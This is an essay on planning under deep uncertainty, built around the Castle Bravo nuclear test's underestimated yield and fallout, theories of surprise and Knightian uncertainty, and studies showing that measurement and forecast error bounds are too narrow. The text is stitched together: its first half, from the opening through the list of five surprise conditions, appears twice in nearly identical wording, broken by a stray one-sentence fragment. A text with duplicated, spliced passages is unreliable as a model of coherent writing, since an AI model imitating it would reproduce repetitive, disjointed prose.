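# Planning for outcomes far beyond a model's predictions under deep uncertainty

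## Deep uncertainty and the ways a result can exceed a prediction

Decision-makers face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, which model of the situation is right, how probable the outcomes are, or how much each outcome matters. Planners of dangerous technologies are often in this position. They usually still work from a model because they need an estimate of the size of an explosion or the spread of a poison, and occasionally the actual result far exceeds that estimate.

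Castle Bravo, a nuclear test that the United States carried out at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, is a well-documented case of a result exceeding its prediction. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the predicted yield as 4 to 8 megatons, a megaton being the energy of a million tons of TNT, while Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives it as 6 to 7. The device released 15 megatons, more than any other American test.

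The harm to people came from fallout, the radioactive debris that drops out of a nuclear cloud. Within five hours, it began to reach the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, about 110 miles away. The fallout looked like snow, and children on Rongelap played with the flakes, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Radiation also sickened 23 Japanese fishermen aboard the Lucky Dragon, one of whom died. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, puts the number of overexposed islanders at about 665. The military evacuated three atolls, and Rongelap became uninhabitable. Public anger contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

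### What the planners got wrong

The fusion fuel contained two isotopes of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. A neutron that strikes lithium-6 splits it into a helium nucleus and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily. The usual explanation of the yield is that the designers counted on lithium-6 and overlooked what lithium-7 would add. Ord and colleagues repeat this explanation, and write that the designers neglected the "decay" of lithium-7, which then supplied most of the energy. The word "decay" is imprecise, because lithium-7 is stable and breaks up only when a fast neutron hits it. The breakup produces helium, tritium and a slower neutron, which can make more tritium from lithium-6.

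The explanation itself is probably wrong as well. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, grant that physicists knew very little about the reaction at the time. A cross section measures how readily a nucleus reacts with a passing neutron, and a paper published on the day of the test put the cross section for one route from lithium-7 to tritium at 50 millibarns. By July Los Alamos had an estimate of 325 millibarns for tritium production, close to the modern value of 302. But Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, report that calculations with the laboratory's modern codes show lithium-7 contributed little to Bravo's yield. A colleague at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with that laboratory's codes. The article cites a laboratory report for the calculations but does not reproduce them, so outsiders cannot check them from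 the article. Still, the two sets of codes agree, and nobody has comparable calculations that support the lithium-7 explanation. Bates and Chadwick suspect the equations of state, which describe how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, but they concede that the real reason may never be fully understood.

The 15-megaton yield was not a complete surprise. Eleven days before the shot, the designers gave the task force's scientists an upper limit on the yield. The designers did not expect the device to reach this limit but wanted the safety planning to allow for it. Kunkle and Ristvet report that it was high enough to include 15 megatons. The task force's policy was to protect equipment against the most probable yield and people against the largest possible one. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had gone further and set the distances for aircraft using a private upper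 limit above 15 megatons, which may have saved lives.

The fallout forecast failed for a different reason. The Ivy Mike test released 10.4 megatons in November 1952, and investigators could account for only about 5 percent of its debris. Many planners concluded that the rest had lodged in the stratosphere, where air mixes very little vertically, and would sink only after it had dispersed and lost most of its radioactivity. For Bravo they therefore modelled the source of the fallout as a column 15 miles across that stopped at the base of the stratosphere. They then added margins by counting 12 hours of significant fallout where experience suggested 6, including particles down to 70 micrometres where earlier studies had stopped at 100, and widening the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10.

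The actual cloud rose into the stratosphere and spread there to a width of about 100 miles. Coarse grains fell from it quickly, and some were half a millimetre across when they reached Rongelap. All three margins had been set around the wrong fallout source. Months earlier, a naval laboratory had made a cross-check by scaling up the fallout from a surface explosion in Nevada that was thousands of times weaker, but the resulting pattern also placed the inhabited atolls outside the danger area.

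Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that fallout would have hit the atolls even at the design yield. They cite a later 7-megaton test in the same series, whose cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes and still growing. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the defence agency, and much of their history answers accusations against the task force, so their view of its good faith calls for some caution. Their account of the physics is better supported, because it fits the fallout's particle sizes and arrival times on the islands.

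### Three sources of surprise

A probability distribution divides a total probability of one among the possible outcomes or ranges of outcomes. Most of the probability usually lies near the middle, and the tails are the far ends, where outcomes are extreme and rare. An error bound is the range in which a forecaster expects the true value to lie, ideally with a stated probability. The July estimate for lithium-7 was 325 plus or minus 75 millibarns, and the modern value falls within that range of 250 to 400. An error bound can only account for the errors that the estimator thought of.

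A surprise is an outcome outside the credible range in the planner's model. Bravo's yield surprised anyone who had planned on 4 to 8 megatons but not those who had planned on the upper limit, while the fallout surprised nearly everyone in charge.

The mildest source of surprise is a rare draw from a correct model. Bounds that should hold nineteen times in twenty will fail one time in twenty, even when the forecaster has made no mistake. The sensible response is to widen the margin, based on how often the planner can tolerate a failure, or to keep a reserve to cover the loss. Rebuilding the model would waste effort and might make it worse.

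Model error is a fault in the theory, the model or the calculation behind the prediction. Extra margin helps less here than planners might hope, because they normally calculate it with the same faulty model. A check that does not share the fault is more useful, such as a second team, a different theory or a measurement in the relevant conditions. Ord and colleagues class Bravo as a model failure, and that classification still holds after the correction about lithium, although nobody can now say where in the yield calculation the fault lay. They also make the more general point that a calculated probability of disaster holds only if the argument behind it is sound.

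An unimagined event is an outcome that nobody had listed, so nobody gave it a probability. Margins and checks of the listed outcomes do not cover it. A planner can still limit how much any single failure would destroy, keep some means of rescue at hand, prefer steps that can be undone, and watch for signs of something unusual. Bravo does not fit this definition cleanly, because its planners had considered fallout from the stratosphere but misjudged how fast it would come down. In July 1953, the chief of airborne sampling on the Mike test had reported possible fallout from the stratospheric part of that test's cloud. The planners regarded the matter as academic because they estimated that such particles would take more than 12 hours to fall.

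These categories overlap, and the result alone seldom shows which one applies, so people pick the explanation that suits them. On 31 March 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had shifted and carried the fallout over the islands. He was claiming bad luck, and if he was right, the remedy was to wait for steadier weather. The task force's commanders replied within two weeks that the important upper winds had differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, well within normal error. If they were right, waiting for better weather would have left the islanders in danger, and the next test needed a different model of the cloud.

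### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from what economists now call Knightian uncertainty. Under risk, the decision maker knows the probabilities, as a casino does, or an insurer with long records of house fires. Under Knightian uncertainty, the decision maker may be able to list the outcomes but has no sound basis for assigning them probabilities. Two well-informed people may then give probabilities a thousandfold apart, with no record of past cases to settle the matter, and a planner learns very little by averaging them. One can object that Knightian uncertainty never really occurs, since a person can always name a credence, the probability they would assign on the evidence they have, but being able to name one does not resolve such disagreements.

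Deep uncertainty is the broader concept, and its usual reference is *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003). It covers ignorance or disagreement about the model and the value of the outcomes as well as about the probabilities. A 1954 dispute among the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers involved most of these. To reduce local fallout, the task force fired some of its devices from barges in the lagoon, where the explosion would lift less solid debris than on a reef. Willard Libby, a chemist on the advisory committee, thought this was a mistake because he believed coral debris brought radioactive material down quickly and nearby, and that without it more would spread around the world. Others on the committee found the idea implausible, but they lacked the data to settle the question. Even if they had agreed on the physics, they would still have had to weigh a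 heavy dose for a few islands against a light dose for everyone.

In a later research brief, *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2006) write that many long-term problems are so complex and contingent that scientists cannot make definitive predictions about them. They propose looking for strategies that work well across a wide range of plausible futures.

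### Reporting the chance of surprise

Decision makers mostly learn about uncertainty from reports written by others. In *False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment*, Parker and Risbey set two requirements for such reports. A report must be faithful, which means describing the uncertainty as its writer believes it to be. It must also be complete, which means taking account of all the relevant evidence and every significant source of uncertainty, including the risk of surprise.

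A faithful uncertainty estimate is no more precise than the evidence supports. Suppose an official will adopt a policy only if the probability of some outcome exceeds 0.65. An expert who thinks the evidence supports only "between 0.6 and 0.8" but writes "0.70" in effect makes the decision for her. Where the evidence is thin, Parker and Risbey recommend giving a range of plausible values without probabilities, giving an order of magnitude, or admitting that almost nothing is known.

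Completeness is harder to achieve. One method for combining climate models gives zero probability to any interval of change that no model in the study predicts, which treats the models as covering everything the climate could do. Parker and Risbey trace surprises to two kinds of gap. Some surprises come from known unknowns that the analyst explored badly. Bravo's fallout fits this kind, since the planners knew that they did not know how much debris would stay in the air. Others come from factors that the analyst never recognised as relevant, and Parker and Risbey call these genuine surprises. Their example is the Antarctic ozone hole, which scientists later explained by a previously unknown interaction of industrial chemicals, clouds and sunlight.

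There is an obvious objection: if nobody knows what the unknown factors are, nobody can put them in a report. Parker and Risbey accept the premise and deny that the conclusion follows. An analyst cannot say what the missing factor is, but may have good evidence that the situation is one in which missing factors are likely. They list five conditions that raise the risk, other things being equal:

- the system is complicated and nonlinear;
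- the analyst knows little about it;
- the analyst is overconfident about what he or she knows;
- the system has produced genuine surprises before;
- the system is now under conditions unlike those in which people studied it.

At least two of these were visible before Bravo. The planners had very few surface explosions to learn from. Only one was near Bravo's size, and they had failed to find most of that explosion's debris.

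I think the answer succeeds against the objection as stated, though what it delivers is modest.

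## Deep uncertainty and the ways a result can exceed a prediction

Decision-makers face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, which model of the situation is right, how probable the outcomes are, or how much each outcome matters. Planners of dangerous technologies are often in this position. They usually still work from a model because they need to estimate the size of an explosion or the spread of a poison, and the actual result occasionally far exceeds the estimate.

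A well-documented case is Castle Bravo, a US nuclear test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the predicted yield as 4 to 8 megatons, where a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives it as 6 to 7 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, the largest of any American test.

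The harm to people came from fallout, radioactive debris from the nuclear cloud. Within five hours, it began to reach the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, about 110 miles away. The flakes looked like snow, and children on Rongelap played with them (National Security Archive, 2024). Radiation also sickened 23 Japanese fishermen aboard the Lucky Dragon, one of whom died. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, puts the number of overexposed islanders at about 665. The military evacuated three atolls, and Rongelap became uninhabitable. Public anger contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

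### What the planners got wrong

The fusion fuel contained two isotopes of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. A neutron that strikes lithium-6 splits it into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily. The usual explanation of the yield is that the designers counted on this reaction and overlooked what lithium-7 would add. Ord and colleagues repeat this explanation, writing that the designers neglected the "decay" of lithium-7, which then supplied most of the energy. "Decay" is the wrong word, because lithium-7 is stable. A fast neutron has to hit the nucleus to break it into helium, tritium and a slower neutron, which can then make more tritium from lithium-6.

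The lithium-7 explanation is probably wrong as well. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, grant that physicists knew very little about the reaction at the time. A cross section measures how readily a nucleus reacts with a passing neutron. A paper published on the day of the test put the cross section for one route from lithium-7 to tritium at 50 millibarns. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate of 325 millibarns for tritium production, close to the modern value of 302. But Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, found from calculations with the laboratory's modern codes that lithium-7 had contributed little to Bravo's yield. A colleague at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with its codes. The article cites a laboratory report for the calculations but does not reproduce them, so outsiders cannot check them there. Still, agreement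 between two laboratories' codes is better evidence than an explanation that people have mostly repeated. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the problem lay in the equations of state, which describe how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, but they concede that nobody may ever fully understand the reason.

Eleven days before the shot, the designers sent the task force an upper limit on the yield. They did not expect the device to reach it, but they wanted the safety planning to allow for it. Kunkle and Ristvet report that this limit was high enough to include the 15 megatons the device produced. The task force's policy was to protect equipment against the most probable yield and people against the largest possible one. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had gone further and set the distances for aircraft using a private upper limit above 15 megatons, which may have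 saved lives.

The fallout forecast failed for a different reason. The Ivy Mike test released 10.4 megatons in November 1952, and investigators could account for only about 5 percent of its debris. The working explanation was that the rest had lodged in the stratosphere, where air mixes very little between heights, and would sink only after it had dispersed and lost most of its radioactivity. The planners did not consider this proven and kept their rule about the direction of the upper winds. But for Bravo they assumed that the fallout would come from a column 15 miles across that stopped at the base of the stratosphere. They then added margins by counting 12 hours of significant fallout where experience suggested 6, including particles as small as 70 micrometres where earlier studies had stopped at 100, and widening the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10.

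The real cloud rose into the stratosphere and spread there to a width of about 100 miles. Coarse grains fell from it quickly, and some that reached Rongelap were half a millimetre across. All three margins had been set around the wrong fallout source. A cross-check months earlier had not helped either. A naval laboratory had scaled up the fallout from a surface explosion in Nevada that was thousands of times weaker, and the resulting pattern also placed the inhabited atolls outside the danger area.

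Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that fallout would have hit the atolls even at the design yield. They cite a 7-megaton test in the same series, whose cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes and still growing. Their view of the task force's good faith calls for some caution, because Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the defence agency, and much of their history answers accusations against the task force. Their account of the physics is more reliable, since it fits the particle sizes and arrival times on the islands.

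### Three sources of surprise

A probability distribution assigns each possible outcome, or range of outcomes, a share of a total probability of one. Most of the probability usually lies near the middle, and the tails are the far ends, where outcomes are extreme and rare. An error bound is the range in which a forecaster expects the true value to lie, ideally with a stated probability. The July estimate for lithium-7 was 325 plus or minus 75 millibarns, or 250 to 400. The modern value falls within that range, but an error bound can cover only the errors that the estimator thought of.

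A surprise is an outcome outside the range that the planner's model treated as credible. Bravo's yield surprised anyone who had planned on 4 to 8 megatons but not those who had planned on the upper limit, while the fallout surprised nearly everyone in charge.

The mildest kind of surprise is a rare outcome from a correct model. Even if the model is right, bounds with 95% coverage will miss about one outcome in twenty. Planners should respond with a wider margin, set by how often they can tolerate a miss, or with a reserve to cover the bad outcomes. Rebuilding the model would be wasted effort and might make it worse.

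Model error is a fault in the theory, model or calculation behind a prediction. Extra margin is of limited help against it, because planners normally calculate the margin with the same faulty model. A check that does not share the fault helps more, such as a second team, a different theory or a measurement in the conditions that matter. Ord and colleagues class Bravo as a model failure, and in this broad sense the label still fits after the correction about lithium, although nobody can now say where in the yield calculation the fault lay. They also argue more generally that a calculated probability of disaster holds only if the argument behind it is sound.

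An unimagined event is an outcome that nobody had listed and so nobody had given even a small probability. Margins and checks of the listed outcomes don't cover it. A planner can still limit how much any single failure would destroy, keep a means of rescue ready, prefer reversible steps, and watch for signs of anything odd. Bravo is an imperfect example, because its planners had considered stratospheric fallout but misjudged how fast it would come down. In July 1953, the director of airborne sampling on the Mike test had reported possible fallout from the stratospheric part of that test's cloud. The planners regarded the matter as academic because they estimated that such particles would take more than 12 hours to come down.

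These categories overlap, and the result alone seldom shows which one applies, so people can choose the explanation that suits them. On 31 March 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had shifted and carried the fallout over the islands. If this bad luck was the cause, the remedy would have been to wait for steadier weather. Within two weeks the task force's commanders replied that the important upper winds had differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, well within normal error. If they were right, the next test needed a different model of the cloud, because steadier weather alone would have left the islanders in danger.

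### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, the decision maker knows the probabilities, as a casino does, or an insurer with long records of house fires. Under what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, the decision maker may be able to list the outcomes but has no sound basis for their probabilities. A person can always name a credence, the probability they would assign on the evidence they have, and one can argue from this that Knightian uncertainty never really occurs. But two well-informed people may name credences a thousandfold apart, with no record of past cases to settle the matter, and a planner learns very little by averaging the two.

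Deep uncertainty is the wider notion (the usual reference is Lempert, Popper and Bankes, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, 2003). It covers ignorance or disagreement about the model and the value of the outcomes as well as about the probabilities. A dispute among the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers in the 1950s involved most of these. To reduce local fallout, the task force fired some of its devices from barges in the lagoon, where the explosion would lift less solid debris than on a reef. Willard Libby, a member of the advisory committee, thought this might be a mistake because he believed coral debris brought radioactive material down quickly and close by, and without it more would spread around the world. Others on the committee found the idea implausible, and the committee lacked the data to settle the question. Even if the members had agreed on the physics, they would still have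 had to decide whether a heavy dose on a few islands was worse than a light dose worldwide.

In the later research brief *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2006) describe long-term problems that are too complex and contingent for scientists to predict definitively. They propose looking for strategies that work well across a wide range of plausible futures.

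### Reporting the chance of surprise

Decision makers mostly learn about uncertainty from reports written by others. *False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment*, by Parker and Risbey, sets two requirements for such reports. A report must be faithful, which means it describes the uncertainty as its writer really believes it to be. It must also be complete, accounting for all the relevant evidence and every significant source of uncertainty, including the risk of surprise.

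A faithful report of uncertainty is no more precise than the expert thinks the evidence supports. Suppose an official will adopt a policy only if the probability of some outcome exceeds 0.65, and an expert thinks the evidence supports only "between 0.6 and 0.8" but writes "0.70". The range falls on both sides of the official's threshold, so by reporting a single number above it, the expert has in effect made the decision for her. Where the evidence is thin, Parker and Risbey would have the expert give a range of plausible values without probabilities, give an order of magnitude, or admit to knowing almost nothing.

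The demand for completeness is harder to meet. One method for combining climate models gives zero probability to any interval of change that no model in the study predicts, as if the models covered everything the climate could do. Parker and Risbey trace some surprises to known unknowns, gaps that the analyst recognised but explored badly. Bravo's fallout fits this category, since the planners knew they did not know how much debris would stay in the air. Parker and Risbey reserve the term "genuine surprises" for those that come from factors the analyst never recognised as even potentially relevant. Their example is the Antarctic ozone hole, which scientists later explained by a previously unrecognised interaction of industrial chemicals, clouds and sunlight.

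There is an obvious objection: if nobody knows what the unknown factors are, nobody can put them in a report. Parker and Risbey accept the premise and deny that the conclusion follows. An analyst cannot say what the missing factor is, but may have good evidence that the situation is one in which missing factors are likely. They list five conditions that raise the risk, other things being equal:

- the system is complicated and nonlinear;
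- the analyst knows little about it;
- the analyst is overconfident about what he or she does know;
- the system has produced genuine surprises before;
- the system is now under conditions unlike those in which people studied it.

The planners could have seen at least two of these before Bravo. They had very few surface explosions to learn from. Only one was near Bravo's size, and they had failed to find most of the debris from that explosion.

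This meets the objection as stated, but the list yields no number, and Parker and Risbey say that an analyst will rarely, if ever, be justified in giving a precise probability of surprise. They offer no test of how well the conditions predict surprises, and most new technologies would satisfy several of the conditions. The list does rule out some cases. For example, someone who takes an aspirin for a familiar headache can reasonably neglect the risk. Where the risk is not negligible, they recommend a less precise report. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did something like this in 2007. Its experts gave ranges for future warming that were wider than many of the 5-to-95-percent ranges in the modelling studies, and still called them only "likely", meaning a probability above 0.66. Parker and Risbey approve of such adjustments but complain that readers often could not tell whether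 the adjustments covered unknown factors or only known ones that the models had explored badly. They also warn that exaggerating the uncertainty can delay a decision that the evidence already supports.

Some of the alarms raised before Bravo proved excessive. Before the Mike test, scientists met to consider whether the explosion might set off an underwater landslide and a tsunami, and two researchers studied whether its dust could cool the whole Earth. They found no appreciable chance of a change in climate, and no tsunami came. The authorities had also moved the people of Ujelang Atoll onto a ship for fear of fallout, but little fallout appeared. For the Castle tests, the planners therefore adopted a policy of avoiding evacuations if they could. Kunkle and Ristvet attribute this policy partly to the misleading experience of Mike and partly to tight budgets. How should anyone plan for outcomes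 larger than the model predicts when nobody can put a trustworthy probability on them? And do alarming possibilities usually prove benign on closer study, so that a planner may reasonably discount the next one?

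## How often results fall outside their stated error bounds

Scientists usually report a measurement as a value plus or minus a standard uncertainty, which estimates how far the result is likely to be from the true value. If the errors follow a normal, bell-shaped curve, the true value lies within one standard uncertainty about 68 percent of the time and within two about 95 percent of the time. Physicists call one standard uncertainty a sigma, and a result should miss by more than five sigma about 6 times in 10 million. Researchers can test these percentages by comparing old results with later, more accurate measurements and counting how often the old results missed by more than their stated uncertainty.

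### Old measurements against better ones

In an early test of this kind, *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared values from early compilations with much more accurate ones from a later compilation, according to Shlyakhter (1994) in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*. The reported uncertainties were consistently too small. A well-known case is Robert Millikan's 1912 oil-drop experiment, which measured the charge of the electron. Henrion and Fischhoff note that 15 years later his result turned out to be off by 0.6 percent, or three sigma, because he had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air.

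Shlyakhter, a physicist at Harvard, extended the work in a second 1994 paper, *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*. He paired the earliest measurement of each quantity with the most recent one and calculated

x = (new value − old value) / old stated uncertainty.

In 1961 the recommended mass of the electron was 0.510976 million electronvolts, with an uncertainty of 0.000007. By 1990 it was 0.51099906, so the old value was off by 3.3 times its stated uncertainty, or 3.3 sigma. Shlyakhter compared pairs of old and new values like these. He kept only pairs in which the new uncertainty was at least four times smaller than the old one, so that he could treat the new value as the true one. He also dropped errors of ten sigma or more as probable blunders. That left 79 pairs for elementary particles, 185 for the magnetic moments of atomic nuclei and 76 for neutron scattering lengths,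 which describe how strongly nuclei scatter neutrons.

Between 15 and 30 percent of the old values were off by more than two sigma, compared with 5 percent under a normal distribution. About 5 percent were off by more than four sigma, roughly 700 times the normal-distribution rate. The filter had already removed the worst cases, so the real rate of large errors was higher.

Shlyakhter found a similar pattern in about 200 repeated measurements of uranium in soil around a former weapons plant at Fernald, Ohio, which suggests that the pattern is not confined to unusually hard measurements. Lawyers had requested the repeats to establish whether the original data would stand up in court. Practice did not obviously help. Successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime came closer to the modern value, but the physicists reduced their stated uncertainties at about the same pace, so their errors,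 measured in sigma, did not shrink.

### Forty-one thousand measurements

*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), the largest study of this kind, covers about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, with at least five independent measurements of each. The measurements came from medical trials, nuclear physics, particle physics and interlaboratory comparisons, in which several laboratories measure the same thing without knowing the expected answer or each other's results.

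Bailey did not need to know the true values, because he compared the measurements of each quantity with one another in every possible pair. For two results x₁ and x₂ with uncertainties u₁ and u₂, the disagreement is

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²).

If one laboratory reports 80 ± 3 and another reports 100 ± 4, their results differ by 20 and the combined uncertainty is 5, so they disagree by four sigma. The table gives the share of disagreements larger than each of three thresholds, weighted so that each measurement counts equally. It includes a small extra set of measurements of seven physical constants.

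| Field | Over 2 sigma | Over 5 sigma | Over 10 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Normal curve | 4.6% | 0.000057% | effectively zero |

If errors were normal and uncertainties correctly stated, we would expect fewer than one in a million pairs of measurements to disagree by more than five sigma. At the medical rate, 20,000 pairs in a million would disagree by that much, about 35,000 times as many as expected, and at the interlaboratory rate, 120,000 would.

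Simple overconfidence about the size of the errors cannot explain this. If every laboratory stated half its real uncertainty, an apparent five-sigma disagreement would really be 2.5 sigma, and about 1.2 percent of pairs would exceed it, which is close to the medical figure. But an apparent ten-sigma disagreement would really be five sigma, which should still almost never happen, and in medicine disagreements that large occurred 3 times in 1,000. The data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values become rarer much more slowly than under the normal curve. In nuclear physics, disagreements of more than ten sigma were only about four times rarer than those of more than five. Near the middle of the distribution, the stated uncertainties were fairly accurate, and some physicists may even have overstated them.

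Old data and careless work do not explain the heavy tails either. Most of the interlaboratory data were recent, and dropping results from before 2000 left the tails just as heavy in most fields. The lightest tails came from six experienced national laboratories measuring physical standards such as length and mass. Bailey estimates that even for work of that quality, about 0.1 percent of results would be five-sigma outliers, at least a thousand times the rate under a normal distribution. When the same laboratories analysed chemical samples, such as mercury in salmon, their tails were much heavier.

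Later replications in psychology show a similar pattern. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies, and Bailey could calculate the disagreement between original and replication for 87 of them. The disagreement exceeded two sigma in 31 percent of those 87 and five sigma in 2.3 percent, though the second figure represents only two studies.

Pairwise comparison cannot detect an error that all the measurements share, so Bailey treats his figures as a lower limit on how heavy the tails are.

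### Ranges for populations, energy and epidemics

Forecasters did worse than physicists in Shlyakhter's data. He compared the low and high variants of United Nations population projections from the early 1970s with the outcomes for 1985. The variants had no stated probability, so he assumed that each range had a 68 percent chance of containing the outcome. Assuming a higher probability would have made the forecasts look worse. His two accounts give different numbers of countries (114 and 133), but both report very large errors relative to the ranges, even after he excluded the most extreme cases.

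Shlyakhter also examined US government projections of energy production and use in 1990, which forecasters had made in 1983, 1985 and 1987 for about 180 sectors of the economy. The 1987 forecasts had somewhat smaller errors, as expected with only three years to go, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so outcomes fell far outside them about as often as before. He left out about a quarter of these cases as too extreme for the model's own uncertainty to explain.

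A more direct test asks experts for a range and states the probability it should carry. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers, clinicians and virologists, nearly all of them between 7 and 16 April 2020. For each of four questions about the position at the end of the year, the experts gave a range that they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the answer. If they had judged their own uncertainty well, about 75 percent of the ranges would have done so. The actual shares were:

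- 36 percent for deaths in the United Kingdom;
- 40 percent for infections in the United Kingdom;
- 42 percent for the worldwide death rate among infected people;
- 57 percent for the same rate in the United Kingdom.

The median expert forecast 30,000 British deaths from COVID-19, and the official count was 75,346. Members of the public did much worse. Their ranges contained the correct answer only 8 to 20 percent of the time. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from March 2020, also found that healthcare workers forecast better than other people but still inaccurately.

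The April survey has weaknesses. Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media, and the experts had little incentive to be careful. They also gave a single best guess before their range, which tends to pull the range towards the guess. For three questions, the "true" answer was itself an estimate. Still, specialists in the United States had made similar errors a few weeks earlier. Less than a week before 22 March, eighteen infectious-disease modellers gave a combined 80 percent range of about 7,000 to 24,000 reported US cases by that date. The count reached 33,404. Their much wider range for deaths over the whole year, from 195,000 to 1.2 million, did contain the outcome.

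Recchia and colleagues also cite a review by Lin and Bier of about 5,000 ranges that professionals gave within their own fields. The experts meant each range to have a 90 percent chance of containing the truth, but in all 27 studies the ranges contained it less than 90 percent of the time on average. But weather forecasters, who soon learn whether they were right, judge their uncertainty well. An analysis of more than 3,500 forecasts by intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident, possibly because they expected to answer for their mistakes.

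### Why the bounds are too narrow

Taking more data reduces random error but not systematic error, which pushes every reading the same way. Millikan used a wrong value for the viscosity of air, and timing a thousand more oil drops would not have corrected it. Anyone who used the same value would have shared his error. In 1996 Germany's national measurement institute reported a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 standard deviations from the accepted one. The team took eight years to trace the discrepancy to a plausible but wrong assumption about one component of the apparatus. Gravity is an extreme case because the force is so weak and nothing can shield an experiment from it. *Measurements of the Newtonian constant of gravitation, G* compiles fourteen precise determinations of the constant, and their values span a range more than 30 times the smallest uncertainty any team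 claimed.

Sometimes researchers leave a mechanism out of their error estimates altogether. During the first five years of a large particle collider near Geneva, physicists measured the mass of a particle called the Z boson without considering the local railway. Better monitoring then revealed odd variations in the magnetic field, and after a long investigation they found that electric current from the railway was leaking through the collider's vacuum pipe.

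Researchers also anchor on earlier results. They look hard for a mistake when a new value differs sharply from the accepted one, but may stop looking when it agrees. Measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below today's. Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar* analyses this case as a "bandwagon effect". Bailey found traces of the effect across physics, where two results were more likely to agree if they were published close together, but found no such pattern in medicine. Shared methods could also produce the pattern, but either way, agreement among recent results is weaker evidence than it seems.

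Forecast ranges often describe only the variation within one model. Analysts typically produce the low and high variants by running the same model with different inputs, such as faster or slower growth, so the range cannot account for anything the model leaves out. Unexpected migration contributed to the extreme errors in the population projections, as did governments that misreported their figures for political reasons.

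Bailey suggests a model of how such causes could produce heavy tails. Researchers look for hidden errors by changing the conditions of an experiment and seeing whether the result changes. These checks usually reveal a large error, but they can miss it if there are few of them or if they share the same apparatus, theory and people. In the model, the number of independent checks largely determines how quickly misses become rarer as they get larger, and the observed tails correspond to only a few such checks. The model would explain why the national laboratories, which regularly compare methods and results, did best on physical standards. It fits the data but assumes a particular distribution of hidden errors. Bailey supports that assumption mainly by analogy with failures in other complex systems, such as power grids and spacecraft.

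### Widening the bounds

Shlyakhter proposes a correction based on past errors. He supposes that each error does follow a normal curve, but that its real width is the stated width multiplied by an unknown factor of at least one. A parameter u describes how much that factor varies. For u of 1 or more and misses of at least three sigma, the probability of a miss larger than x is approximately

e^(−x / (0.7u + 0.6)).

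The physical measurements fit u = 1, which gives a five-sigma miss a probability of about 2 percent, close to what Bailey later found for particle physics by a different method. The population and energy forecasts fit u = 3, which raises the probability to about 16 percent. To contain the truth 95 percent of the time, a range must extend about 3.8 sigma on each side for physical measurements and about 8 for the forecasts, compared with 1.96 under a normal distribution. An analyst would find the past record that most resembles the problem at hand, take u from it, and widen the stated range to match. Shlyakhter wants the widening done openly and as a last step, so that a reader who disagrees can undo it.

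The correction widens a range in both directions. Errors in the energy projections were about equally likely to be too high or too low. British experts underestimated the number of deaths from COVID-19 but overestimated the worldwide death rate among infected people, with a median estimate about twice the later figure. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, four of seven published best-case scenarios predicted more deaths than occurred.

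Wider error bounds can weaken the evidence for a hazard. Shlyakhter looked at 31 studies of leukaemia in people exposed to electromagnetic fields at work. Four found a statistically significant increase in risk, a result that chance alone should produce in about one study in forty. But significant results were about as frequent as large errors in physical measurements, so ordinary unsuspected error might account for them. He still thought it premature to conclude that the fields were harmless, because errors in classifying who was exposed tend to hide a real effect.

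The size of a miss in sigma also doesn't measure its consequences. The 1961 value for the electron mass was wrong by 3.3 sigma, but that was less than 0.005 percent and harmed no one. The yield at Castle Bravo was about two and a half times the prediction, and the fallout injured people.

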